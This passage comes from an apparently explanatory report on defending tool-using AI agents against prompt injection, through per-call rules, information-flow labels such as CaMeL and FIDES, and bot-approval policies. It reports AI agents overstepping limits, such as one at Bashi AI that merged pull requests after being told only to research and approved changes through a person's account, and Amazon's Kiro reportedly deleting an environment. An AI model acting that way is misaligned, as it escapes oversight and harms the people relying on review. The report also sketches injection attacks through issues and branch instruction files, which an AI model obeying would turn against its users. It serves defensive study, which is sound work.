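A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If so, the new rules need approval. Shi and colleagues let the user or developer decide whether a person reviews each request for approval or software accepts or refuses it automatically.

### How much the rules block, and how much work they cost

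The systems were tested in different ways, so their results do not give a simple ranking:

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks | Questions for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 on average, against 14.0 with no rules | Blocked forwarding in one test attack, except in a task that called for it | None by default |
| MiniScope | Not measured | Not measured | 18–60% of simulated Gmail requests |
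| Progent | About as many as with no rules | With the rules, 1.0% succeeded on AgentDojo (39.9% without them) and 3.9% on ASB (70.3% without) | 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo added permissions |
| Sapien | 1–5 fewer of 97 on AgentDojo | Rules excluded 93–95% on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon | None; the agent receives the refusal |

ASB, like AgentDojo, tests prompt injection against simulated tools, while Toolathlon has longer tasks in more realistic software.

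Tsai and Bagdasarian also tried two fixed policies. The first prohibited every change, and the agent completed none of the 20 tasks because they all required writing something. The second prohibited only deletion, and the agent completed 12.2 tasks, about the same as with Conseca, but the policy did not stop it from forwarding mail when it shouldn't. Some tasks failed under Conseca partly because it refused harmless steps that they did not strictly require, such as creating an empty summary file, and the simple agent could not find another way to continue.

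Progent's main results come from deliberately unfavourable tests in which the software accepted every request for more permissions, as a careless user might. Fewer attacks succeeded when it refused every request, and none succeeded on AgentDojo when a person reviewed the rules. The main tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, as both the agent and the rule-writer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% succeeded with it. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because such attacks stay within the permissions the task needs.

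Tiffany and colleagues put Sapien through a harder test, in which they assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the rules permitted any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. A simple list of permitted tools ruled out 83–87% of the AgentDojo attacks, so most of the protection there came from removing tools that the task never used.

That works less well when the attacker wants to misuse a tool that the agent needs. Tiffany and colleagues wrote such attacks for Toolathlon. In one, the user wants a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants the agent to change a rejection to a strong recommendation. The agent must write the summary either way, so limiting it to one file does not prevent the attack. Across all 212 attacks, Sapien's rules excluded 64.6%, while a list of tools excluded only 32.4%.

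It is still unclear how often these systems would interrupt a real user. Progent's 6% is a share of rule changes, so it does not show how many questions someone would face in a day. MiniScope's figures come from a simulation of three months of Gmail use, with simulated users. One of these, played by a language model, had to answer four times as many questions when the system asked about each type of call separately. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the time a task took, not counting time spent waiting for answers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongful refusals, user burden and delay as well as blocked attacks, and none of these evaluations covers all four.

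### Can an attacker mislead the model that writes the rules?

Conseca, Progent and Sapien all use a language model to help restrain a language model. If an attacker misled the model that writes the rules, ordinary code would enforce bad rules. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem circular, but reply that Sapien's rule-writer normally sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so an attacker cannot reach it. Turning a request into rules is also a more limited task than carrying the request out over many steps.

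There is good evidence for isolating the model that writes the rules. In tests by Shi and colleagues, rules written from the user's request alone and not changed later cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. They also attacked the model that updates the rules, again accepting every request for more permissions, and attack success rose only slightly.

A model given clean input may still write rules that are too broad. Zhu and colleagues gave several models a plan and a list of which scopes permitted which calls, and asked them for the least privilege that would suffice. The commercial models matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time, and the two open models did so 20–34% of the time. When tasks involved several services, Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices allowed 1.47 times as many calls as MiniScope's on average, and GPT-5's allowed 1.12 times as many. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026)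 cites another study in which frontier models both left out permissions that a task needed and granted sensitive or unused ones.

A rule can also be too narrow because the model has not seen the data. In one of Sapien's failures, the user's request said "London Luxury Hotel" but the database entry was "London Luxury", so a rule that required the full name blocked a legitimate step.

It is also hard to decide which input to trust. Conseca's prototype trusted file names and email addresses, though Tsai and Bagdasarian note that an address could contain malicious instructions. A branch name in the example repository carries the same risk, because the outside contributor can choose it. Even the user's request may be unsafe, since users may paste in text from a web page or a customer's message, as Zhu and colleagues point out. A rule-writer that reads the whole request would read that text too.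 Progent and Sapien treat the request as safe.

For some tasks, trusted input does not contain enough information to write the agent's rules. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, nobody can write useful rules without reading the list. Sapien first allows the agent only to fetch the page, then gives the page to the rule-writer to produce the remaining rules. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this respects the user's intent, because the user chose to let the list define the task. Anyone who could edit the list could add a malicious task openly, without a prompt injection.

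That defence is reasonable for a list that only the user can edit, but much weaker if the maintainer asks the AI agent to fix whatever issue 40 describes, because the contributor wrote that issue. Tiffany and colleagues allowed for this in their security tests by assuming that a rule-writer given an attacker's text would permit every call.

For work on public issues, the maintainer therefore needs an outer limit that no model can change. Progent supports this with fixed rules written by people. A call that these rules forbid stays forbidden even if the rules for the current task allow it. The maintainer could permanently forbid the agent to merge or to edit workflows, then let the model set narrower rules for everything else. The fixed rules also limit the damage if the model writes a bad rule by mistake.

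### When a tool does more than its rules describe

Zhou and Zhang compare the assumptions behind these methods. Conseca depends on its trusted background information actually being trustworthy. MiniScope depends on services offering narrow enough scopes and on the agent having a suitable plan available. Progent depends on who may approve new permissions and on whether the rules correctly reflect what each tool does.

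A tool's behaviour can change without anyone noticing. If a tool that edits documents starts sending copies to an outside service, its name and inputs may stay the same, so every call still satisfies the old rules. Zhou and Zhang propose describing each tool's effects, including where it sends data, and comparing them with the permissions the user granted. Somebody would have to update the descriptions whenever the tool changed, which is difficult for a service whose code the user cannot inspect.

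A call can also bring the agent new permissions. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend $20 on one isolated cloud machine with read-only access. The purchase passes every check, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks, which nobody meant to give the agent.

Their design separates buying something from being allowed to use it:

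1. The agent proposes the purchase, and the system sets aside any budget it needs.
2. The system places the order.
3. When the machine arrives, the system puts it in quarantine, where the agent cannot use it.
4. The system reads the provider's records to find out what the machine can actually do.
5. It activates the machine only if those powers, together with everything else the agent holds, fit the original grant.

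In the example, the machine would stay in quarantine. If it passed the check, the agent would receive a handle that works only through the system, and the system would also check each later use.

Checking the combination in step 5 allows rules that cannot be expressed as separate permissions, such as letting an agent read sensitive data or publish, but never both. The same rule would have caught the combination in GitLost if it had been applied to the permissions granted at the start.

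The system also has to apply each limit across the whole task. Otherwise, an agent limited to one active worker might use four aliases to sign up for four free workers, without spending any money. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar problem in which an agent allowed to buy one item asks two other agents to buy it. Each has its own permission for one purchase, so together they buy two items without either exceeding its limit. To prevent this, the system must reserve the single purchase for one agent before either places an order. If that order times out, the reservation should stay in place until the system has confirmed whether the purchase went through.

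Zhu and Wang tested their rules on prepared sequences of events covering five kinds of resource. The rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorisation. These tests show that the design handles the failures Zhu and Wang anticipated, but they do not measure how well it would work with an agent doing varied tasks for real users.

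The design also requires every purchase and later use to pass through the system, and providers to supply reliable information. Zhu and Wang examined 32 units of material from five outside sources, and none by itself contained everything needed to approve a resource. Because the system does not activate anything whose powers it cannot establish, an agent might be unable to use legitimate purchases from poorly documented services.

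## Can a system withhold privileges according to where an instruction came from?

A system can do this if it records what an agent has read and uses that record to decide what the agent may do. Per-call rules such as Progent's limit which calls an agent can make, but they don't identify whose text led to a particular call. *Information-flow control* tracks this by labelling data, carrying the labels along as programs process the data, and checking them before any consequential action.

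In the earlier example, text in issue 40 led an agent to use a valid capability to merge pull request 12. A system that tracked information flow could have blocked the merge because the agent had already read the contributor's issue.

### Biba's low-water-mark rule

In 1977 Kenneth Biba, of the research organisation MITRE, described a simple rule of this kind. Every program and every item of data has an *integrity level*, a number that expresses how far the system trusts it. When program p reads item x, its level becomes

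level(p) ← min(level(p), level(x))

From then on, p may change only things at or below its new level. Like a low-water mark, the level can fall during a run but never rise.

Suppose the example repository gives the maintainer's text level 2 and the contributor's text level 1. Merging requires level 2 and adding a label requires level 1. One run of the agent might go as follows:

| What the agent reads | Item's level | Agent's level afterwards | May it add labels? | May it merge? |
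|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer's request | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| The contributor's issue 40 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| The maintainer's approval of pull request 12 | 2 | 1 | yes | no |

After the second step, nothing in issue 40 can cause a merge, because the platform rejects the merge command even if the contributor's injection succeeds every time.

In the third step, the agent can't merge pull request 12 even though the maintainer really has approved it. Once the agent has read a public issue, it can't merge anything for the rest of the run, even if the issue was an ordinary bug report. The maintainer could start a new run for the merge, or have the agent merge before it reads any issues.

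The maintainer also had to set the requirement for labels at level 1, because the agent has to read an issue before labelling it. The contributor can therefore still influence the labels.

Biba's rule also limits what a program can write to storage it shares with others. If Cline's shared cache had been marked as high-integrity, the issue-sorting job could not have written to it after reading a stranger's issue.

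### Hiding low-level text from the agent

An agent can keep its level if it never sees anything below that level. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes such a filter for Agentic Workflows, the product in the GitLost demonstration. A maintainer chooses a minimum level, and the filter removes everything below it before the agent reads the results:

| Level | What it covers |
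|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and code on the main branch |
| approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators |
| unapproved | Content from contributors, including some first-time ones |
| none | Content from people with no history in the project |

According to GitHub, the default minimum on public repositories is "approved". With that setting, the example repository's agent would never receive the contributor's issue and so could not sort it. GitHub's *Example* of an automated maintenance agent therefore lowers the minimum to "unapproved".

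Some projects have run into the problem. *[integrity] DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) counted 174 removals on 31 March and 265 on 1 April. Two issue-sorting workflows accounted for 72% of them because they tried to read the same issues from outsiders in run after run.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, lets an agent use untrusted text without that text determining what the agent does next. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the system divides the work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the data, while the *quarantined* model reads the data but has no tools. Willison, a software developer, had proposed this division in 2023, and CaMeL adds labels that stay with each value from step to step.

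Suppose a user asks the system to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. The planning model turns the request into a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder. It writes this program without seeing the email.
2. An interpreter, which carries out the program line by line, fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
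3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the rule for that tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policy already lists the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise CaMeL can ask the user.

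An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox has no effect, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one. A more carefully written email might make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design would have sent the reminder to that address, but CaMeL stops at step 5.

For the issue-sorting agent, the program would read issue 40, have the quarantined model choose a label from a fixed list, and add that label to the issue. The issue number would come from the event that started the run, so the contributor could not redirect the label to another issue, which Google's example script allows.

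Somebody still has to write and update the rules for each tool. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden and warn that users who are asked too many questions may approve everything. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises the concern that features of the restricted Python used in CaMeL's programs, such as error handling, make it difficult to establish in advance where data can flow.

### FIDES: labels inside the agent's loop

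CaMeL's planning model has to settle the whole plan in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent choose its next step after each result. FIDES labels every piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both pieces are, and only people who may read both may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

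FIDES can then enforce two rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if it chose that action in a trusted context.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Like TaintAWI, FIDES assumes that any part of a conversation may have shaped the model's answer, so the answer inherits the labels of everything in it. Left at that, FIDES would work like Biba's rule, and one untrusted email would restrict the agent for the rest of the task. To prevent this, FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent then has several options:

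| What the agent does with the hidden text | What the agent sees | Effect on later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passes it to another tool | Only the variable's name | None |
| Has a quarantined model summarise it into another variable | Only the new variable's name | None |
| Asks the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and looks at the answer | "Yes" or "no" | A rule may still allow them |
| Reads the text itself | Everything | Consequential actions are blocked |

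Suppose the user asks the agent to look for a meeting request in three emails and create a calendar event if it finds one. The agent asks the quarantined model whether there is a request and reads the answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the agent passes to the calendar tool without reading it. The emails have influenced the agent's decision by one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction.

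Even a one-bit answer can matter a great deal. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a workflow asks a source whether a draft is approved for release outside the organisation. A "yes" releases confidential data, so the workflow also needs to check that the source has the authority to approve the release.

### How many tasks and attacks get through

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. They compared it with an unprotected agent and with one that applied the same rules but did not hide any text. The figures are the percentage of ordinary tasks that each completed when nobody was attacking:

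| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and rules only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text recovered some of the performance lost to the rules, except on travel tasks, where the rules blocked little and the model struggled to use the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's average lead over labels and rules alone grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

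Without protection, 152 attacks succeeded, but none did with the rules in force, whether or not the system hid text. That result assumes correct labels, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks use. They also did not count a few cases that AgentDojo had scored as successes, in which either the rules had blocked the action, the rules permitted it, or the attack had only changed some text.

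CaMeL shows a similar pattern. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it allows almost no successful attacks on AgentDojo and has a high completion rate. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss in completed tasks of up to 30% for designs such as CaMeL and FIDES.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to label-based systems. In practice, people make unprotected agents ask before taking consequential actions. An agent with labels needs to ask only when an action would break a rule. Even simple labelling cut approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5, with no loss in completed tasks.

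### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer who doesn't want to track every value can apply a coarser rule to the whole session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of these in one session. If it needs all three, a person should approve its actions, or the developer should use some other reliable check. An email assistant, for example, could read mail only from trusted senders (dropping A), work without private data (dropping B), or send mail only to trusted recipients (dropping C). An agent may also change which two it has during a session. For example, it can browse the web and then open internal files, provided it loses the ability to communicate at that point.

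A developer can apply the rule by looking at a list of tools, without labelling any data. But the rule is imprecise, because an agent that reads one public web page counts as having property A even if the page does not affect what the agent does next.

Willison (2025) warmly welcomed Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers* because it covers harmful changes as well as data theft, while his own "lethal trifecta" covered only data theft. He soon added the objection that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A (reading a stranger's text) and C (being able to change things) as safe, although an agent with both may do harm without any access to private data.

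Cline's issue-sorting agent supports the objection. Its job held no publishing credentials, so a developer might have classed it as A and C only. The cache it shared with the release workflow could count as a sensitive system, but then the rule works only for a developer who already knows about that weak point. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection and a supplement to least privilege.

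### What happens when attackers adapt

Most of these results come from attacks with fixed wording, which can make a defence look better than it is. Willison describes a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, who kept revising their attacks against 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to allow almost no successful attacks.

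Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated this kind of test and included defences that track information flow. A language model proposes an attack, learns only whether it worked, and revises it over six rounds. These are some of the success rates against an agent running on GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
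| DataFilter | Filters out suspicious text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters out suspicious text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions to a plan, with a model judging changes | 2.6% | 6.4% |

CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Rewording an attack doesn't help against CaMeL if its rules are correct, because it labels values by their source rather than their wording. The same is true of ROPE, a 2026 design by several of the same researchers, which accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace the value back to the user. ROPE reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points.

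The attacker in AutoDojo does not know which defence it faces and only rewrites text, so the test does not measure how often an attacker who knew CaMeL's rules could succeed by looking for harmful actions that those rules permit. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that adapting gave attackers no advantage against one defence that operates outside the model. Their success rate was 4.2% with the fixed attack and 2.6% with the adapted one. The paper did not test CaMeL, which it left for later work.

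### When the untrusted document contains the task

All these designs have trouble when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in somebody else's document. In several of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES's rules block these tasks because the agent would be acting on untrusted text.

Tasks in which the user leaves the choice of action to outside content are the most dangerous to leave unprotected. Ma and colleagues found that fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on these tasks. The rate was 63.9% when the user named the action but left out details such as the amount, and 43.3% when the user gave both.

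AgentDojo contains few tasks that force an agent to change its plan: 6 out of 97, by Li and colleagues' count. They therefore built AgentDyn, in which all 60 tasks do so, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. One group of tasks involves managing a GitHub repository. The results for GPT-4o, plus one specially trained model, were:

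| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models that Li and colleagues tested. They deliberately chose tasks that all require something CaMeL forbids, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in everyday work. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which removed a normal way around a blocked step. But a maintainer who asks an agent to fix whatever issue 40 describes is giving it this kind of task.

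Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, tells the agent about the labels and rules so that the agent can plan around them. The agent can also ask the user to *endorse* a document, which makes the system treat it as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, for example, the user would have to approve ten separate actions without endorsement, but endorsing the email first lets the agent carry out all ten. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES with no human help, and it cut the number of requests to the user by a factor of up to 1.9.

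That convenience depends on the user reading the email carefully. Approving each action separately would give them ten chances to notice something odd, whereas a single endorsement covers anything an attacker slipped in among the items. The tests don't measure this risk, because Kolluri and colleagues counted requests when nobody was attacking and assumed the user would agree.

### Wrong labels and generous exceptions

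A label is only as reliable as the method that assigns it. GitHub's filter goes mainly by the author, so anything posted from a stolen maintainer account counts as "approved". So does content from recognised bots such as Dependabot, whose pull requests often quote release notes written by the updated package's authors. The filter also approves everything in a private repository, which could include a customer's message that an employee has pasted into an issue.

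More detailed labels would help with some of this. Zhou and Zhang describe SPIDES, which labels each part of a web page and checks those labels before an agent clicks or types. An advertisement could then have a lower level than the page around it. Another recent design, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so an outsider's text does not reach the second agent as a request from the first.

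A system can let people deliberately override the trust level it gave a text because of its source. On GitHub, a maintainer can raise an outsider's issue to "approved" by adding a chosen label or, after turning on another option, by reacting with a thumbs-up or a heart. People use those reactions to be polite or to show that they have the same bug, so a maintainer could easily approve a stranger's text by accident. Adding a dedicated label such as "safe-for-agent" is a much clearer decision, although the maintainer still needs to know whether the approval applies after a later edit.

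GitHub's filter also covers only one of the two dangers that FIDES addresses. It tracks which data came from private repositories, but does not yet stop an agent from posting it publicly. An agent that accepts a harmful request from an approved account could still leak a private file, as in GitLost.

### Harmful results from a permitted plan

Even with correct labels and a fixed plan, untrusted text can affect the values that the plan uses. In the issue-sorting program, the contributor can still get the quarantined model to return "urgent". In Costa and colleagues' example of an agent that summarises emails and posts the result, one email could make the quarantined model write an empty summary. The agent would post it because the user asked it to send that person a summary.

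Labels don't correct an agent's poor judgement either. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the descriptions of the transactions, which outsiders can write, but showed the amounts. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without checking the payment's description. The agent had read only trusted data, so the rules allowed the change.

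FIDES could block the empty summary with a stricter rule that requires the content of a message to be trusted as well as the decision to send it. But then the agent could not send a summary of any email from outside, which was the task.

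## When may a bot act without human review, and can its approval replace a person's?

When rules and labels are not enough to decide whether an agent's work is acceptable, many projects have a person approve it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security standard for producing software, sets conditions for skipping that approval. At the highest of the four source code levels in version 1.2, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch. Both must be human, and they can be either the uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers.

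SLSA's *Source* lets an organisation give a "trusted robot" a perpetual exception to merge changes without two-person review. A trusted robot is automation that the organisation has authorised "to act in explicitly defined contexts", and whose identity and codebase nobody can influence unilaterally. *Source* gives Dependabot and bots that move code between repositories as examples.

An earlier SLSA draft defined a trusted robot as automation with an authentic identity that could "propose and/or approve changes". The current definition drops the power to approve and adds the condition about the codebase. An organisation can therefore exempt a bot from the two-person rule, but it can't count the bot as one of the two people. An exemption shows that nobody reviewed the change, whereas a robot's approval could be mistaken for a review.

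### Can an AI agent be a trusted robot?

Suppose the maintainer of the example repository wants the AI agent to fix small errors that people report in issues and to merge its own fixes. The agent has its own account, and two people must approve any change to its program and standing instructions. SLSA's definition, read literally, covers this agent because it mentions the robot's identity and codebase but not its inputs. Leaving inputs out makes sense because almost every useful bot reads something that outsiders control. SLSA gives Dependabot as an example even though it reads version numbers and release notes that package authors write.

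But the condition about the codebase is presumably meant to stop any one person from deciding what the robot does. Reviewing an AI agent's program does not prevent this, because a contributor's unreviewed issue can affect the agent much as a change to its program would. If the agent also loads instruction files from the branch it is working on, whoever wrote that branch can arguably change part of the agent's codebase on their own.

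The rule's wording supports an exemption for this agent, but its purpose does not. The maintainer could satisfy both by defining the context narrowly. The exemption might cover only runs in which the agent has read nothing from outsiders, which source labels could establish. Alternatively, it might cover only changes that ordinary code can check completely, such as a new version number in one file. An agent that writes code in response to strangers' issues would still need a reviewer. Even a narrow exemption depends on identifying the change correctly, as the misuse of Dependabot's updates showed.

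### Meta's automatic approvals

Meta makes a similar distinction inside the company. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the amount of code in each change a person submits roughly doubled in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together these figures imply about three times as much code per developer, and reviewers have been falling behind. Meta's answer is a system called RADAR, which lets some changes in without human review. Its checks depend on where a change came from:

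| Source of the change | What has to pass |
|---|---|
| A program whose steps people have fully specified | The program itself, which people approve once |
| A program that uses a language model to write changes | Each change: fixed rules, a risk score and an AI review |
| An AI agent working from a standing prompt | The same checks, plus the prompt's record over 60 days and a daily limit |
| A person | Each change: the same kinds of check, plus conditions on the author and the files |

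Meta gives a blanket exemption from human review only to programs that do the same thing every time. An AI reviewer can approve a change only if it is at least 8 out of 10 confident and places every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code. A standing prompt that has caused a production incident in the past 60 days does not qualify. Approved changes from bots take effect after a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

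RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and let in 331,720. Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as frequent. RADAR selects changes partly by a score that predicts incidents, so they should cause fewer incidents even if the AI review adds nothing. The figures therefore do not show that the AI reviewer is as good as a person. Sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results would be a fairer test.

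RADAR also excludes open-source code, so its record provides little evidence about changes from strangers. PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, has adopted an open-source version of RADAR called GreenLight. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), GreenLight can approve pull requests from PyTorch's own maintainers.

### What GitHub and GitLab allow

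GitHub and GitLab now both have coding agents and AI reviewers, which GitHub sells as Copilot and GitLab sells as Duo. GitLab calls a pull request a merge request.

| | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start the coding agent? | People with write access | Usually a person, whose own permissions also limit the agent |
| Who appears as the author? | Copilot, with the requester as co-author | The requester on the merge request, the agent's service account on the commits |
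| May the requester approve the change? | No | Not by default |
| Can the AI reviewer's approval count? | Yes, if administrators allow it | GitLab has proposed this |

If someone asks an agent for a change and then approves it, only one person has considered the change. GitHub therefore does not count the requester's approval towards the required approvals, according to its *Review output from Copilot*. GitLab gets the same result by recording the requester as the merge request's author, because by default authors cannot approve their own merge requests.

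GitLab's *Composite Identity* describes a token that names both the service account and the person. GitLab allows an action only if both have access, which is the overlap rule. When an agent runs without a human request, the service account is the only author, so the ban on self-approval doesn't exclude any person, and someone who set up the run could presumably approve its work. The way an agent is started can also affect whether it may review. GitLab's *DAP reviewer assignment*, a development ticket, describes one way to start an AI review that is unavailable to non-human users and another that works for a merge request written by a bot.

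GitLab also has a version of SLSA's exception. Since version 18.2, an organisation can let named service accounts and tokens bypass its approval policies, according to GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies*. GitLab's *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* proposes letting the AI reviewer approve changes as well as comment on them.

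On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced a public preview in which Copilot's approval of a pull request can satisfy the rule on required approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, and GitHub cancels the approval if anyone adds a commit.

When Copilot reviews a pull request, it takes its instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change. GitHub does this so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. The feature becomes riskier if Copilot's approval counts, because whoever proposes a change can then influence the decision to accept it, using an instruction file like those in the GitInject tests. Leaving instruction files off the list of paths that Copilot may approve would probably help, because a pull request that altered one would then need a person's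 approval.

GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can also automatically review pull requests by bots, including its own coding agent. GitHub's guidance on that agent requires a human to review and merge its work. A maintainer who turns on Copilot's approvals should test whether the repository's settings enforce this requirement, because if they don't, Copilot might give the only approval for code it wrote.

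GitHub also treats the coding agent like an outside contributor, so workflows do not run on its changes until a person approves them. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove that step. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges the security risk but notes that waiting for approval delays the test results.

### Approvals that an agent submits as a person

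These rules all depend on knowing which accounts belong to people. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined twelve weeks of records at Bashi AI, a financial software startup where Manji is technical lead. Coding agents there worked through their operators' GitHub accounts.

From 3 to 16 October, the company merged 263 pull requests into its main branch, not counting those from a dependency bot. Every one had passed its tests and had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In some of these cases the agent passed on Manji's decision and in others the agent decided, but nobody recorded which. For 57 of the 71, the change itself also carried a marker showing an agent's involvement, so an agent may have both written and approved it while GitHub showed two people.

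Manji's account, and any agent using it, could also change the branch protection rules. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Written instructions did not reliably restrain agents. In August, Manji told an agent only to research and report, but it merged two pull requests. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, 35 of which existed only as text.

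This is one company's account of itself, and the lead had approved of delegating reviews to agents. It still shows that a perfect approval record can hide whether a second person reviewed the change, which a two-person rule is meant to ensure. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people change branch protection. A project can also list people as the owners of its code and require an owner's approval. Agents can still post reviews, but their approvals do not meet the requirement.

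### An AI coding tool at Amazon Web Services

A bot using a person's permissions can cause harm even without an attacker. The Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 after engineers let its AI coding tool Kiro make changes. According to The Standard's summary, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* relays that employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval.

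Amazon disputes much of this. It blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the interruption was brief and affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also reports Amazon's explanation that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

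The two accounts differ, but in both, the tool could do what it did because a person's access was too wide. Kiro's request for authorisation would not have supplied a second opinion, because it goes to the engineer already using the tool. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants companies to treat AI models as insiders who may make mistakes. Many companies already require two people for a dangerous operation, however much they trust the employee who proposes it. Nadella thinks the same rule should apply to an AI tool, even when a trusted engineer is running it.

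### How much does a person's approval show?

A second person's approval helps only if that person checks the request. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve requests with less and less thought as they keep arriving. At Bashi AI, reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests once the approval rule was in force. Manji notes that this shows some reviews led to objections, but not how closely anyone read.

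Acceptance rates for an agent's permission prompts have the same limitation. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful:

| User | Harmless requests accepted | Harmful requests accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the harmful ones | 990 | 0 | 99% |
| Refuses ten harmless ones by mistake | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Accepts everything | 990 | 10 | 100% |

People could therefore have a high acceptance rate whether they judge requests perfectly or don't judge them at all. To measure how much protection the prompts give, a company would have to include some requests it knows are harmful, prevent them from taking effect, and count how often people refuse them.

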